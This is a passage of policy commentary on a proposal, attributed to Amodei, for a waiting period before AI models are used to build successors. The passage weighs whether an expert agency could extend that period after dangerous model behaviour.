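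Whether an agency can extend the waiting period could matter more than the period's initial length. Amodei's proposal would let an expert agency extend the 60 to 90 days substantially. If a model behaved dangerously, the agency could bar developers for a year or more from using it to build a successor, without a new law from Congress. Developers could still train new models with older tools, so this would not be a full halt, but unlike a fixed 90-day wait, it would give the government a way to slow the most dangerous part of the race.
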